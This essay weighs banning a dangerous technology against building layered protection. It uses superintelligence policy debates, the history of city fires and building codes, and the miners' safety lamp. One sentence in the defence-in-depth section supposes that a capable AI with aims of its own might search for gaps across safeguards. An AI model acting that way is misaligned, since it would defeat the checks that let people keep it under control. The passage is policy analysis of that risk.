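# Banning a dangerous technology or building protection against it

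## The question and the analogy with fire

People can respond to a dangerous technology by pressing for a ban or by keeping it and finding safer ways to live with it. Governments outlawed germ weapons, but fire became far less deadly without a ban. The same choice has come up over artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some scientists and politicians want governments to forbid its development, while others would rather build up defences as the technology advances. Writers on both sides use fire as an example but draw opposite lessons from it.

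### Bans and protection

A ban is a legal prohibition on making, using or developing something. Bans vary in scope. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids a whole technology. A building code that rules out timber for outer walls forbids only a material, and people may still build houses and light fires in them. Other bans forbid a particular use. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives an example in *No silver bullet*, an essay for The Roots of Progress. Medieval towns required people to cover their fires after a certain hour, and the word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover the fire".

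A ban can also apply to a technology that does not exist yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would end only when scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public firmly supports building it. This makes it a moratorium, a ban that ends after a set time or when stated conditions are met. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*, allowed for controllable AI tools that solve particular problems in health, energy or education. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible treaty for such a halt, which could last decades.

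Protection also comes in more than one form. Protective technology is equipment or technique that reduces the harm from a danger, such as a sprinkler, a gas mask or a software patch. A safety institution is a lasting organization or system of rules for inspection, testing, insurance, standard-setting or emergency response. Equipment usually depends on an institution. For example, a hydrant is of little use without a trained fire brigade whose hoses fit it and a water company that maintains the pressure.

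In practice, bans and protection overlap. Building codes protect people, and many of their rules are prohibitions. Nobody ever banned fire as a whole, but many of its fuels and uses have been banned. A halt can also give people time to develop protection. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI research so that the industry can build safeguards.

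### Crawford's argument from fire

Large parts of cities used to burn down regularly. Crawford gives a short list of examples, from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923. Such fires are now rare, which he attributes to a combination of better pumps and water supplies, faster alarms, electric light, brick and concrete walls, and usable exits, rather than to any single invention.

No single protection against fire was enough, so cities needed several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Crawford compares trying to prevent every stray spark to lining up dominoes and then making sure that the first one never tips over. Taking away the fuel is more reliable, but even after cities had learned to keep most fires inside a single building, people in that building kept dying until new rules gave them a way out. He finds the same pattern on the roads, where seat belts, crumple zones, traffic lights,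 driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving all contributed to safety.

Crawford uses this history to argue for welcoming proposals that add "any increment of security". He says some people who work on AI safety dismiss any measure that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable, and he finds this all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive.

Some made-up numbers show why he may be right. Suppose that five safeguards each miss one fire in five. If they fail independently, only about one fire in 3,000 gets past all five (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). The risk is higher if one cause can disable several safeguards at once. A drought that empties the water mains, for example, disables both the hydrants and the sprinklers, so the two together protect no better than one. Unlike fire, a hostile government searches for gaps, and a capable AI with aims of its own might too, in which case whatever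 defeats one safeguard may well defeat the others.

Someone could also accept that each protective measure helps and still think that all of them together are not enough. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) agrees that other measures may lower the risk from AI, but "not to an acceptable level", and therefore wants an international ban first. Crawford's history of fire supports adding layers of protection, but it leaves open how many are enough and whether there will be time to add them.

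Crawford grants that half-measures can lull people into false security, and that some disasters may be too severe to learn from. In the comments under his earlier essay, *Draft for comment: towards a philosophy of safety*, a reader quoted the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies become safer by trial and error, and that making trials more costly also throws away chances to reduce existing hazards. Crawford largely agreed, but replied that with existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, there is "literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes". In the essay itself, he also accepts bans on research, provided they are narrow or temporary.

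### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, bases his argument on that exception. In *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, a 2017 essay for NPR, he wrote that people invented fire extinguishers after messing up with fire, and seat belts after messing up with cars. He called the same approach "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, because people need to get those right the first time.

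Tegmark explained the reasoning more fully in November 2025 in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Ball is a policy researcher who had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the transcript that The Cognitive Revolution published, Tegmark argues that as technology grows more powerful, a single mistake can do more damage. Below some threshold, he says, a society can learn from its mistakes, as it did when it brought in seat belts and speed limits after people had died in cars, but above that threshold even one mistake is too many.

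Tegmark puts hydrogen bombs past this threshold. Nobody may buy one, and he may not start plutonium research in his own laboratory, however careful he promises to be, because society could not absorb a mistake and he could not pay for the damage. He thinks superintelligence is even further past the threshold. He cites calculations that the worst nuclear war would kill 99% of Americans, leaving about three million alive. If people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no survivors to do better next time.

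Tegmark's position is narrower than a general call for caution, because he is content to keep learning from mistakes with most technology, including most AI. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also treats bans and protection as compatible. The 2017 essay first recommends investment in AI safety research, and then a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons.

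Ball defended the older order of events, in which people build a technology and gain experience with it, courts deal with the harms that turn up, companies and experts settle on standards, and governments eventually write those standards into law. He said that rules officials draw up before anyone has that experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He conceded that lawsuits are a poor remedy for extreme events. If someone used a company's model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a court could bankrupt the company and the victims would still go largely uncompensated. But he doubted whether extinction by AI is a danger to plan for, since he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen. Ball and Tegmark therefore both accept that some dangers call for action in advance, but disagree about whether superintelligence is one of them.

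### Why the threshold matters

The distinction is older than the current argument about AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether those people can recover, calling risks "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if they can't. Fire was manageable because no fire was terminal for humankind. A fire was terminal for the people it killed and could be terminal for a town, but there were always other towns, whose inhabitants could look at the ruins and change how they built. Bostrom counted even the world wars and the Black Death as endurable for humankind. He thought that waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage was unworkable for global terminal risks.

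Even a small risk of such an outcome adds up if people take it repeatedly. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare this to gambling in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A gambler who keeps accepting a tiny chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything and be unable to keep playing. They call this ruin. They argue that precaution should settle the matter only where ruin is possible, and that people can weigh ordinary harm against other considerations.

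If each disaster has a probability *p* of being unrecoverable, and the disasters are independent, the probability of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table illustrates how much the chance of surviving 20 disasters depends on *p*. In its last two rows, people learn enough from each disaster to halve the chance that the next one is unrecoverable.

| Chance that a disaster is unrecoverable | Chance of surviving all 20 |
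|---|---|
| 0.01% every time | 99.8% |
| 1% every time | 82% |
| 10% every time | 12% |
| 10% at first, halving after each disaster | 81% |
| 50% at first, halving after each disaster | 29% |

City fires belong above the top row because none of them could have ended humanity, so people could keep learning from them for centuries. The fourth row is the best case for Crawford's side, because fast learners who start at a 10% risk do almost as well as people who face a steady 1% risk. But learning begins only after the first disaster. In the last row, that disaster alone halves the chance of survival, and no later improvement can reverse the loss.

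The same formula gives a rough idea of how much each response can help. A ban mainly reduces the number of disasters, and protection mainly reduces the chance that each one is unrecoverable. Suppose there would otherwise be 20 disasters, each with a 10% chance of being unrecoverable. A ban that prevents half of them raises the chance of survival from 12% to 35%, while protection that cuts the 10% chance to 1% raises it to 82%. With some other numbers the ban would help more, and a ban that everyone obeyed would prevent all the disasters.

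Nobody knows the numbers for new dangers. Taleb and colleagues try to get round this by treating ruin as infinitely bad, so that no benefit could justify any real chance of it. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, because hardly any activity has a risk of exactly zero. They reply that people may ignore some risks because they are so close to zero, and they point to the trillions of natural variations the Earth has survived. Someone still has to decide which risks those are, and their own choices are open to dispute. They class genetically modified crops as a possible source of global ruin and nuclear energy as a more limited danger, and many plant scientists would reject their view of the crops.

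### Five questions to ask of every case

**Were the early disasters survivable?** A disaster was survivable if enough people and institutions remained outside it to learn from it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks too few would remain outside a disaster caused by superintelligence. Browne (2026) writes that the chance to avoid "engineering our own extinction" will not come a second time.

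**Did protection come in time?** In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, written for The Roots of Progress, Crawford describes learning from disasters as a reliable path to safety whose only drawback was that people had to die first. With fire, people died for centuries before protection came. A reader of The Roots of Progress newsletter objected that AI and biotechnology can have effects everywhere at once, whereas earlier dangers started out slow and local. Even protection that arrives in time may help less than expected if people take more risks because they feel safer, which is called risk compensation.

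**Could anyone have enforced a ban?** *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a legal paper on superintelligence, warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. A ban between states depends heavily on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying. Critics of a superintelligence moratorium argue that each country would gain by cheating even if all would be better off complying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) responds with a formal model of rival powers in which a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but it also lists the lack of verification as an obstacle.

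**Was there a substitute?** A substitute is a safer product that does the same job as the dangerous one, such as an electric lamp instead of a candle. When one exists, people give up little by obeying a ban, so they have less reason to evade it. Tegmark in effect offers controllable AI tools as a substitute for superintelligence. The dispute is partly about whether these tools could do the same job.

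A ban on fire would have taken away cooking, heating and metalworking along with the danger. As Wildavsky pointed out, a forbidden technology may also be one that would have reduced some other hazard. The losses from a ban are hardest to judge when knowledge or equipment has a dual use, serving both protection and attack. For example, researchers often need to work with a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine against it.

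## City fires: equipment, insurers and building codes

The history of city fires supports Crawford's view that many partial measures add up to safety. It also includes more bans than people tend to remember. London had rules against thatched roofs more than 450 years before it had a fire insurance company. After Chicago banned wooden buildings, inventors there patented new ways of building at about twice the expected rate.

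### Why wooden cities burned

Until the 1860s Americans built mostly in wood, because it was cheap, forests were close by and few people meant their buildings to last. According to Old Structures' *The Enemy* (2020), this way of building became dangerous once American cities grew nearly as crowded as those in Europe. Something was always burning in these cities, including stoves, candles and lamps indoors. Barr (2018) also mentions discarded cigars that smouldered for a long time and, by the mid-nineteenth century, steam trains that carried sparks into the centre of town.

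London's Great Fire of 1666 began in a bakery on Pudding Lane after a long dry summer. The UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London* gives the losses as 13,200 houses, 87 churches and 52 halls of the livery companies, the City's trade guilds. London Fire Brigade's *Early fire brigades* puts the damage at about £10 million, at a time when London's annual income was £12,000.

Chicago burned for two days in October 1871. The city had grown very fast, and wooden slums ran from its outskirts deep into the centre. Coluccia and Squicciarini (2025) report in *Natural Disasters, Industrial Policy, and Innovation* that the fire killed hundreds of people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. About 100,000 of the 300,000 inhabitants lost their homes. The damage came to about $200 million, roughly 2.6% of the country's yearly output. Several alarms raised by citizens never reached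 the fire station, and chaos in the streets delayed the badly equipped firemen. But two thirds of the population still had homes, and the rest of the country could lend money and send architects.

### London's bans on thatch and timber

London already had some fire rules in 1212, when a fire killed an estimated 3,000 people. Shortly afterwards, according to the Museum of London, the City authorities ruled that new houses must have roofs of tiles, shingles or boards, and that owners must plaster over any existing thatch. Towns also restricted the use of fire through evening curfews, but many people were used to keeping a fire burning all night because lighting a new one was troublesome without matches.

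The roofing rules seem to have worked. John Stow, in his 1598 survey of London, credited them with the absence of great fires since. Garrioch (2016), in *1666 and London's Fire History*, likewise finds no really large fire there in the four centuries before 1666. A ban on one roofing material may therefore have protected London for longer than organised fire brigades have existed. But Stow's only evidence was that the fires stopped after the rules came in, and other things may have helped. *Towards a fire history of European cities* (2018) argues that the danger also depended on how people arranged their buildings and used flame, on the climate, and on shifts in world trade.

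The authorities had less success getting rid of timber walls. Successive governments called for brick from 1580 onwards, but most houses still had timber frames in 1666, according to Gresham College's *London's Great Fire and its Aftermath*. On the main streets their upper storeys jutted out over the road, and in the alleys, where a third of the population lived, much of the building was shoddy. Rules for new buildings took effect only as old ones came down, until the Great Fire destroyed more than 13,000 of the old ones within days.

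Parliament passed its rebuilding law, officially titled the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666*, in February 1667. It required all buildings to have brick or stone exteriors because brick was handsomer, more durable and "more safe against future perills of Fire". This Act and a second in 1670 also addressed how fire spreads. Historic UK's *London After The Great Fire of 1666* lists a ban on jutting upper storeys and on signs that stuck out into the street, both of which could carry flames across a narrow lane. Neighbouring houses had to have party walls, solid walls between them that keep a fire on one side. According to Heritage of London Trust's *Legal changes*, surveyors enforced the rules, and streets had to be wide enough to act as firebreaks.

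This ban was unusually easy to enforce because surveyors could see the front of a house from the street, and builders had an acceptable substitute in brick, which was already coming into fashion. Parliament allowed timber where no substitute would work. The Museum of London's summary of the rules includes an exemption for the water house at Broken Wharf, which could be timber because it supposedly couldn't be built in brick or stone.

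Later laws were more exact. The *Fire Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774* sorted London's buildings into classes and fixed the thickness of their walls, requiring at least thirteen inches for the upper brick walls of the first class. But the rebuilding laws did not end London's big fires. Garrioch describes the Great Fire as one of the first in a series of serious fires. Trade later filled the riverside with tall warehouses of flammable goods, and in 1861 a great fire broke out among them in Tooley Street.

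### Why insurers put out fires

In 1680 Nicholas Barbon, an economist and speculator, set up London's first fire insurance company, the Fire Office. By 1690 one London house in ten had insurance, according to Read (2016). Within twenty years the companies had worked out that putting out fires would probably cost them less than paying for new houses, so most of them hired Thames watermen, up to 30 each, as firefighters.

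*Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?* (Sillitoe, 2022) reviewed the published evidence and found that insurance companies told their firemen to attend all fires. A fire in an uninsured house could spread to an insured one, and a brigade at work was good advertising. Sillitoe calls the conclusions tentative and thinks the popular story that firemen stood by while uninsured houses burned may have grown out of real quarrels. From 1708 the first engine to reach a fire was legally entitled to 30 shillings, the second to 20 and the third to 10. Crews raced each other to fires and often found too little water for all of them when they arrived.

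Early fire engines were hand pumps. Richard Newsham's, patented in 1721, threw a continuous jet as long as relays of volunteers kept pumping, and insurers paid for the volunteers' beer. Crawford explains in The Roots of Progress how new equipment removed one bottleneck after another. The hose, invented in the late 1600s, replaced the line of people passing buckets and let firefighters aim water at the base of a fire instead of spraying the building from outside. Hydrants supplied clean water under pressure, so the pump had less to do and no longer clogged with pond debris. Steam pumps, and later diesel ones, delivered far more water and could reach higher floors. Water mains laid for household use often couldn't meet the sudden demand of firefighting, so cities had to enlarge them.

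Insurers protected what they would otherwise have to pay for. Early policies covered buildings but not their contents or the people in them, so the insurers' brigades carried no ladders. In 1828 a charity, the Fire Escape Society, began leaving wheeled ladders on certain streets at night for rescuing people from upper floors.

Ten of London's insurance company brigades merged in 1833 to save money. Their first superintendent, James Braidwood, trained the men and made them study how to fight fires. The weakness of the arrangement became obvious in 1834, when the Houses of Parliament burned down uninsured and the insurers pointed out that they had fought the fire as a favour. By 1861 only a third of London property was insured, but policyholders were paying to protect all of it. After the Tooley Street fire, the companies told the government that they could not go on alone, and a public brigade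 took over on 1 January 1866.

Insurance could also encourage arson. The old essay *Fires in American Cities* criticizes owners who insured failing businesses for more than they were worth and then burned them down.

Equipment did not always keep up with the danger. According to Alexander's *The Problem of Fire and the American City*, fires in nineteenth-century American cities became more frequent and more destructive as industry grew, even though the cities acquired volunteer fire companies, insurance and hydrants. Some much older defences, though, were better than their reputation. *Fires and Firefighting in 18th and Early 19th-Century Paris* (Garrioch, 2017) calls it an urban myth that cities had few defences before modern brigades arrived.

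### Chicago bans wood

American insurers went further and pressed for changes in the law. In 1866 they founded the National Board of Fire Underwriters to reduce their losses. Before the great fire, Chicago restricted wooden buildings only in a small central area, and the first rules after it let the owners on each block vote on whether to ban flammable buildings. After a second, smaller fire threatened the centre in 1874, the insurers got the ordinance they wanted, which prohibited wooden buildings almost everywhere in the city.

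Coluccia and Squicciarini use this ban to study how a prohibition affects invention. They compare patents in Chicago with patents in a "synthetic" Chicago that stands in for one that never burned. The synthetic city is a weighted average of other American cities, with weights that make it resemble the real Chicago before the fire. Ten years after the fire, inventors in Chicago were receiving about twice as many construction patents as the synthetic city. By 1900 the gap was 300 patents a year.

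Rebuilding alone might have increased construction patents, but two further comparisons suggest that the ban was a cause. Most of the increase was in construction with materials other than wood. Boston, which lost 776 buildings and $75 million in its own great fire of 1872, had no significant increase in construction patents. Bostonians had also called for stricter rules, but property interests lobbied against them, and the city repealed even its weak new law in 1873.

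Boston is an imperfect comparison. Its fire did less than half as much damage per inhabitant as Chicago's, and the city had already modernised much of its centre. Patents also measure invention rather than safety, and Boston's new buildings were better fireproofed than its old ones even without a lasting law. Still, the results suggest that prohibition can encourage invention. When Chicago banned the cheap method, builders had a reason to improve the alternatives, including hollow-tile floors, terracotta casings for iron beams and, before long, the steel frames of the first skyscrapers.

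Chicago's landowners favoured tight rules against wooden buildings, while poorer residents feared that the cost of brick would force them out of the centre. In Boston, landowners opposed such rules. Individual owners also had little reason to rebuild well when the buildings around theirs were old and shabby. Boston's owners might have gained by all rebuilding at once, but they could not coordinate this until the fire had levelled the district (American Economic Association, 2017).

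### Faster alarms and automatic water

A fire spreads by igniting whatever is next to it, so it grows faster as it gets larger. If a fire doubles in size every minute and the alarm goes out five minutes sooner, the brigade finds a fire one thirty-second as large. Cities once relied on watchmen who ran, shouted or rang bells to raise the alarm. The telegraph later carried alarms to the fire station at once. The telephone then let anyone give the details of a fire, although lines could be busy until emergency numbers got priority.

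A smoke detector alerts people to a fire early, while a sprinkler starts spraying water without waiting for anyone to notice the fire or for the brigade to arrive. In a typical system, the pipes already hold water, and a sprinkler head releases it once the surrounding air reaches 165°F (74°C), according to CDC's *Fire Sprinkler Systems*.

People may have less than two minutes to get out of a building after a smoke alarm sounds, the Orange County Fire Authority warns. In England the fire service takes an average of 9 minutes and 25 seconds to reach a serious fire, according to the housing ministry's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (MHCLG, 2026). Even a quick brigade will therefore often arrive too late for someone in the room where the fire began, though in time to save the house next door. This helps explain why cities stopped burning down long before people stopped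 dying in large numbers in single-building fires.

### Electric light and Underwriters Laboratories

Electric light replaced most candles and gas flames, but at first it made fires more likely because the wiring and fittings were so poor. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, miles of untried wiring ran through buildings of jute and plaster, and the insurers considered refusing to cover them. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston. He inspected the wiring and the alarms, the organisers added inspections and water supplies, and the insurers wrote the policies. A fire destroyed what was left of the fair in July 1894, after it had closed.

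Merrill opened a small testing laboratory above a Chicago fire station in 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers sent in a device with a description, and engineers burned, corroded, dropped or exploded it, depending on its intended use. Outside experts reviewed the findings. About half of the products passed in the early decades. Manufacturers had to pay whether or not their products passed, so the laboratory's fee did not depend on approval. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which drafts fire codes, built the results into its rules, so a private test could become a legal requirement.

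The fire at Chicago's new Iroquois Theatre in December 1903 showed why testing a sample was not enough. The playbill called the theatre "absolutely fireproof", but a hot lamp set fire to the scenery during a matinee attended by about 1,800 people. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* reports that the extinguishers were tin tubes of baking soda and did nothing. The building had no fire alarm or telephone, so a stagehand had to run for help. Several exits were locked, and other doors opened inwards against the crowd. More than 600 people died, many of them children.

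Later codes required enough exits to empty a building, doors that stayed unlocked and opened outwards, and fire-resistant furnishings. Merrill had also learned from the fake extinguishers that some buyers could not judge an extinguisher for themselves, so in 1906 UL began putting labels on individual products that had passed its tests. Its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples. By 1923 UL was issuing 50 million labels a month.

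### Asbestos

The Iroquois also had an asbestos safety curtain, which stuck on its way down. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that does not burn, had been the subject of UL's first report. In March 1894 Merrill tested an asbestos paper that its maker advertised as fireproof, nonabsorbent insulation. He found that it was fireproof, but also absorbent and a poor insulator.

Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work, along with that of insurers and other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and that the fibres were deadly to people who inhaled them during mining, manufacture or removal. According to its history, asbestos also saved many lives by preventing fires. That is plausible, but the history includes no figure for lives saved to compare with the deaths.

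The failure had much to do with which losses fire insurers covered. They paid for burned buildings, so their engineers tested for fire. A worker's lung disease, which might appear thirty years after exposure, cost them nothing. Public authorities had to act instead, and they acted late. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, more than a century after Merrill's test. By then builders had other ways to protect steel and line walls. The halon gas in some fire extinguishers also turned out to be harmful, because it destroys ozone.

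### The decline of great fires

The best long count of town fires comes from England. Ewen cites a database of provincial fires that each destroyed ten or more houses. It lists more than 500 between 1500 and 1800 but only 99 in the nineteenth century, although towns were growing quickly. Only about 17 of those 99 came in the second half of the century. The sharp fall began after 1760, long before steam pumps, telegraphs or sprinklers were common, and the usual explanation is the use of brick and tile in building.

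It is less certain that laws caused the switch to brick. The economic historians Frost and Jones studied cities in Britain, North America and Australia, and found that the number of fires fell over the nineteenth century even as the population grew. They attribute this to less flammable materials and larger plots, which people could afford as their incomes rose, and say that planning generally contributed little. The Chicago results suggest that a ban could matter a good deal in a particular city. Both findings may be right, since a rule requiring brick is easier to pass and to obey when more people can afford brick.

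The decline continued within living memory. Boston had 417 major fires in 1975 and 40 in 2012, according to a Boston Globe article quoted in *Fires and the market for fire fighters* (2013). In England, only 14% of home fires now spread beyond the room where they started, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government.

### Deaths, sprinklers and smoke alarms

About 7,400 Americans died in fires in 1977 and 3,005 in 2011. The death rate fell by 71%, from 34 per million people to 10. *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed* attributes the decline to several causes, including smoke alarms, sprinkler requirements, public education and safer heaters and cookers.

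U.S. fire deaths have since risen. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* reports 3,920 deaths in 2024, 37% above the record low of 2012. Using death certificates, the U.S. Fire Administration found that the rate rose from 10.8 deaths per million people in 2014 to 13.1 in 2023. England had 254 fire deaths in the year to March 2026, or 4.3 per million.

Sprinklers have the strongest figures of any single device. NFPA Journal (2024) compared fires reported from 2017 to 2021 in American homes with and without sprinklers.

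| Outcome | Homes with sprinklers, compared with homes without |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per 1,000 fires | 89% lower |
| Civilian injuries per 1,000 fires | 31% lower |
| Firefighter injuries per 1,000 fires | 48% lower |
| Average property loss per fire | 55% lower |

Sprinklers reduce injuries less than deaths, partly because people get hurt in fires too small to set off a sprinkler, or while trying to fight the flames before the water comes on. Sprinklers also do little to help someone whose clothes are already burning.

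These comparisons are between homes that were not randomly assigned sprinklers, so the homes with sprinklers may also be newer, have better alarms or house people who are less at risk. Ahrens (2019), in *US Fire Death Rate by State*, found that states' average fire death rates from 2013 to 2017 ranged from 4.6 to 23.5 per million. Rates were higher in states where more people were poor or disabled, smoked, or lived in rural areas. In England, smoking materials start only 7.6% of accidental home fires but account for 27% of the deaths in such fires. A fall in smoking would therefore save lives even if nobody bought any equipment.

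Sprinklers also cannot explain much of the fall in deaths at home, because only 7% of the reported home fires were in homes with sprinklers. Even if sprinklers caused the whole 89% difference, they would have reduced total deaths in home fires by about 6% (0.07 × 0.89).

The share of American homes with a smoke alarm rose from 22% in 1977 to 96% in 2010, according to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*. The NFPA estimates that the risk of dying in a home fire is 60% lower in homes with a working alarm, according to Campus Safety's *Cut Your Risk of Dying in a Home Fire* (2024). People who maintain their alarms may well be careful in other ways too, which could explain part of the difference. Having an alarm installed may not be enough, since 61% of households test theirs less often than they should.

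American home fires killed 7.1 people per 1,000 reported fires in 1980 and 8.9 in 2024, whereas the rate should have dropped if alarms were the main cause of the fall in deaths. Total deaths fell because reported home fires dropped from 724,000 in 1977 to 357,000 in 2017. Alarms could still have helped, since they may let people put out small fires without calling the brigade, which would leave the worse fires in the statistics. Fires also spread faster now because of flammable contents and open-plan rooms, according to NFPA research covered by TheBigRedGuide. A separate account in TheBigRedGuide says deaths per fire have fallen in apartment buildings and risen in one- and two-family houses, where the rules are looser. This is some evidence that the codes themselves save lives, and that equipment does more where an institution makes sure it is installed and working.

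### How long it took

Fires that burned hundreds or thousands of houses disappeared from Europe only during the nineteenth century, according to Garrioch (2024). That was more than six hundred years after London's rules on thatch. Such fires continued for longer elsewhere. Of the 27 great fires on Crawford's list, 17 happened after 1666, the last in Tokyo in 1923. Deaths from fires in single buildings took most of another century to bring down, and in the United States they did not reach their low point until 2012.

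Builders knew how to make a building fireproof long before Chicago burned, as Coluccia and Squicciarini point out, but they seldom did it until afterwards. Much of the delay arose because fireproofing cost money, the benefit went partly to the neighbours, and influential owners could block laws requiring it. A disaster made such laws easier to pass, sometimes only for a few months, and cleared land for new buildings.

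Cities have also had to relearn some lessons about fire. In 1667 Parliament ordered Londoners to build the outer walls of their homes of brick or stone. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The following year the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new high-rise homes in England.

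## The miners' safety lamp: protection that may have invited more risk

The safety lamp protected coal miners, but it also let mine owners reopen pits that they had given up as too dangerous. By contrast, brick walls and fire engines protected people in cities where they would have lived anyway. In 1835 a parliamentary committee counted more deaths in the 18 years after the lamp arrived than in the 18 years before. The committee's figures are too poor to prove that the lamp did more harm than good, although they suggest it.

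### How the lamp worked

Coal gives off methane, which miners called firedamp. The chemist Humphry Davy, in *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines* (1816), traced most of it to "blowers", cracks in the rock that could release gas for years. Deeper mines generally had more firedamp.

Methane burns with twice its own volume of oxygen. Since air is about one-fifth oxygen, the most violent explosions come from roughly one part methane to nine or ten parts air. Below about 5% methane there is too little gas for a flame to spread, and above about 15% there is too little oxygen. A miner with a candle could therefore work safely in a thin mixture until the gas built up or he walked into a richer pocket. John Buddle, the leading mining engineer in north-east England, estimated in 1813 that three-quarters of explosion victims died from "afterdamp", the suffocating gas left behind, rather than from the blast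 itself.

The main alternative to a naked flame was the steel mill, a wheel that someone turned against flints to make a stream of sparks. It gave a weak light, and the sparks could ignite the gas.

In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. A society for preventing such accidents formed the next year, and in 1815 it asked Davy for help. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how Davy and his assistant Michael Faraday went through several designs in under three months. Davy found that an explosion would not pass through a narrow tube, because the walls absorbed too much of its heat. He then realised that fine wire gauze would also stop an explosion, since each hole acts as a very short tube.

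In the finished lamp, a cylinder of gauze surrounded the flame. Air and firedamp entered through the holes, and the firedamp burned inside. The wires drew heat from the burning gas, so whatever came out was too cool to ignite the gas in the mine. The flame also changed when firedamp was present, which warned the miner. George Stephenson, later famous for his locomotives, developed a different safety lamp at about the same time.

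John Hodgson, the rector of the parish that included Felling, and Matthias Dunn, a mining engineer, first tested Davy's gauze lamp underground in January 1816. Robert Galloway's *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* (1882) quotes Buddle's account of hanging one in explosive gas and watching the gauze glow red-hot without igniting the gas around it. "We have at last subdued this monster," Buddle told the people with him.

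### What the committee counted

Explosions continued, and in 1835 the House of Commons appointed a Select Committee to investigate mine accidents. According to R. Nelson Boyd's history *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), the committee compared 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp with 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20%. Later writers usually apply these figures to the north-eastern coalfield. Boyd names no coalfield, but the figures probably cover only part of the country, because they average 27 deaths a year, while the committee estimated 954 deaths in 25 years, or 38 a year, for all the districts that sent returns.

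The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate information. Many counties sent no figures, and Boyd thought the national totals were far too low. The two periods also differ by only 91 deaths, fewer than the Felling explosion alone caused. Another explosion killed 102 people at Wallsend while the committee was sitting. Moving the start or end of either period by a year or two could therefore change the result a great deal.

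Buddle had made a similar comparison six years earlier. The *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* of the House of Lords (1829) covers 34 years, a little under half of them with the lamp. He said that the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" in both periods. Boyd's book wrongly reports him as saying that it had increased. Buddle believed that the lamp had prevented many explosions, but that owners were working mines that "could not now have been in existence at all" without it.

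### Why more miners died

Good evidence supports Buddle's explanation. Walker Colliery, which had closed in 1811, reopened in 1818 with Davy lamps and was still working when Galloway wrote in 1882. Owners also went back for the pillars of coal that miners had left to hold up the roof. Removing a pillar let the rock above break up, which could release more gas.

Galloway's *Annals of Coal Mining* describes how gassy these places could be. At Wallsend, miners reached the Bensham seam in 1820, about 200 feet below the coal they had been working. A candle held to this coal lit gas escaping from many small cracks, and the men beat out the flames with wet sacks. A pipe carried gas from five acres of closed workings to the surface, where it burned in a flame eight or nine feet long for at least 19 years.

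Coal mining was also growing. Boyd puts British output at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816, and by 1829 the collieries on the Tyne and Wear employed about 21,000 people. If production in the area the committee counted grew by more than 20% between its two periods, deaths per ton fell even though total deaths rose. With 50% growth, deaths per ton would have fallen by about a fifth.

Miners in the north-east seem to have begun blasting coal with gunpowder in about 1813, around the time the lamp was introduced, and by 1835 this was normal in the deep northern mines. Blasting sped up the work but could ignite gas. Some pits kept using candles because their managers thought safety lamps and gunpowder were incompatible, or because the miners disliked the lamp's dim light. Some of the deaths after the lamp's introduction therefore happened where nobody was using one.

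Record-keeping improved as well. Before 1813, coroners in the north-east seldom held inquests into miners' deaths. The new safety society pressed magistrates to change this, and inquests became common. Better records would have raised the later count of deaths even if the true number had stayed the same.

### Faults in the lamp, and too little fresh air

Davy's lamp was safe only while the air was fairly still and the gauze fairly cool. A strong current could push the flame through the holes. Soon after inventing the lamp, Davy showed this to Buddle and others by having a jet of gas directed at one. The gauze turned red-hot, and the explosion passed through and singed Buddle's coat. Davy told them to shield the lamp from strong currents, but some mining engineers first heard of the danger at the 1835 hearings. The gauze also rusted easily in damp mines, according to Grace's Guide. Buddle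 testified that his collieries had used 1,000 to 1,500 lamps a day for twenty years without one causing an explosion, but his men looked after them unusually well.

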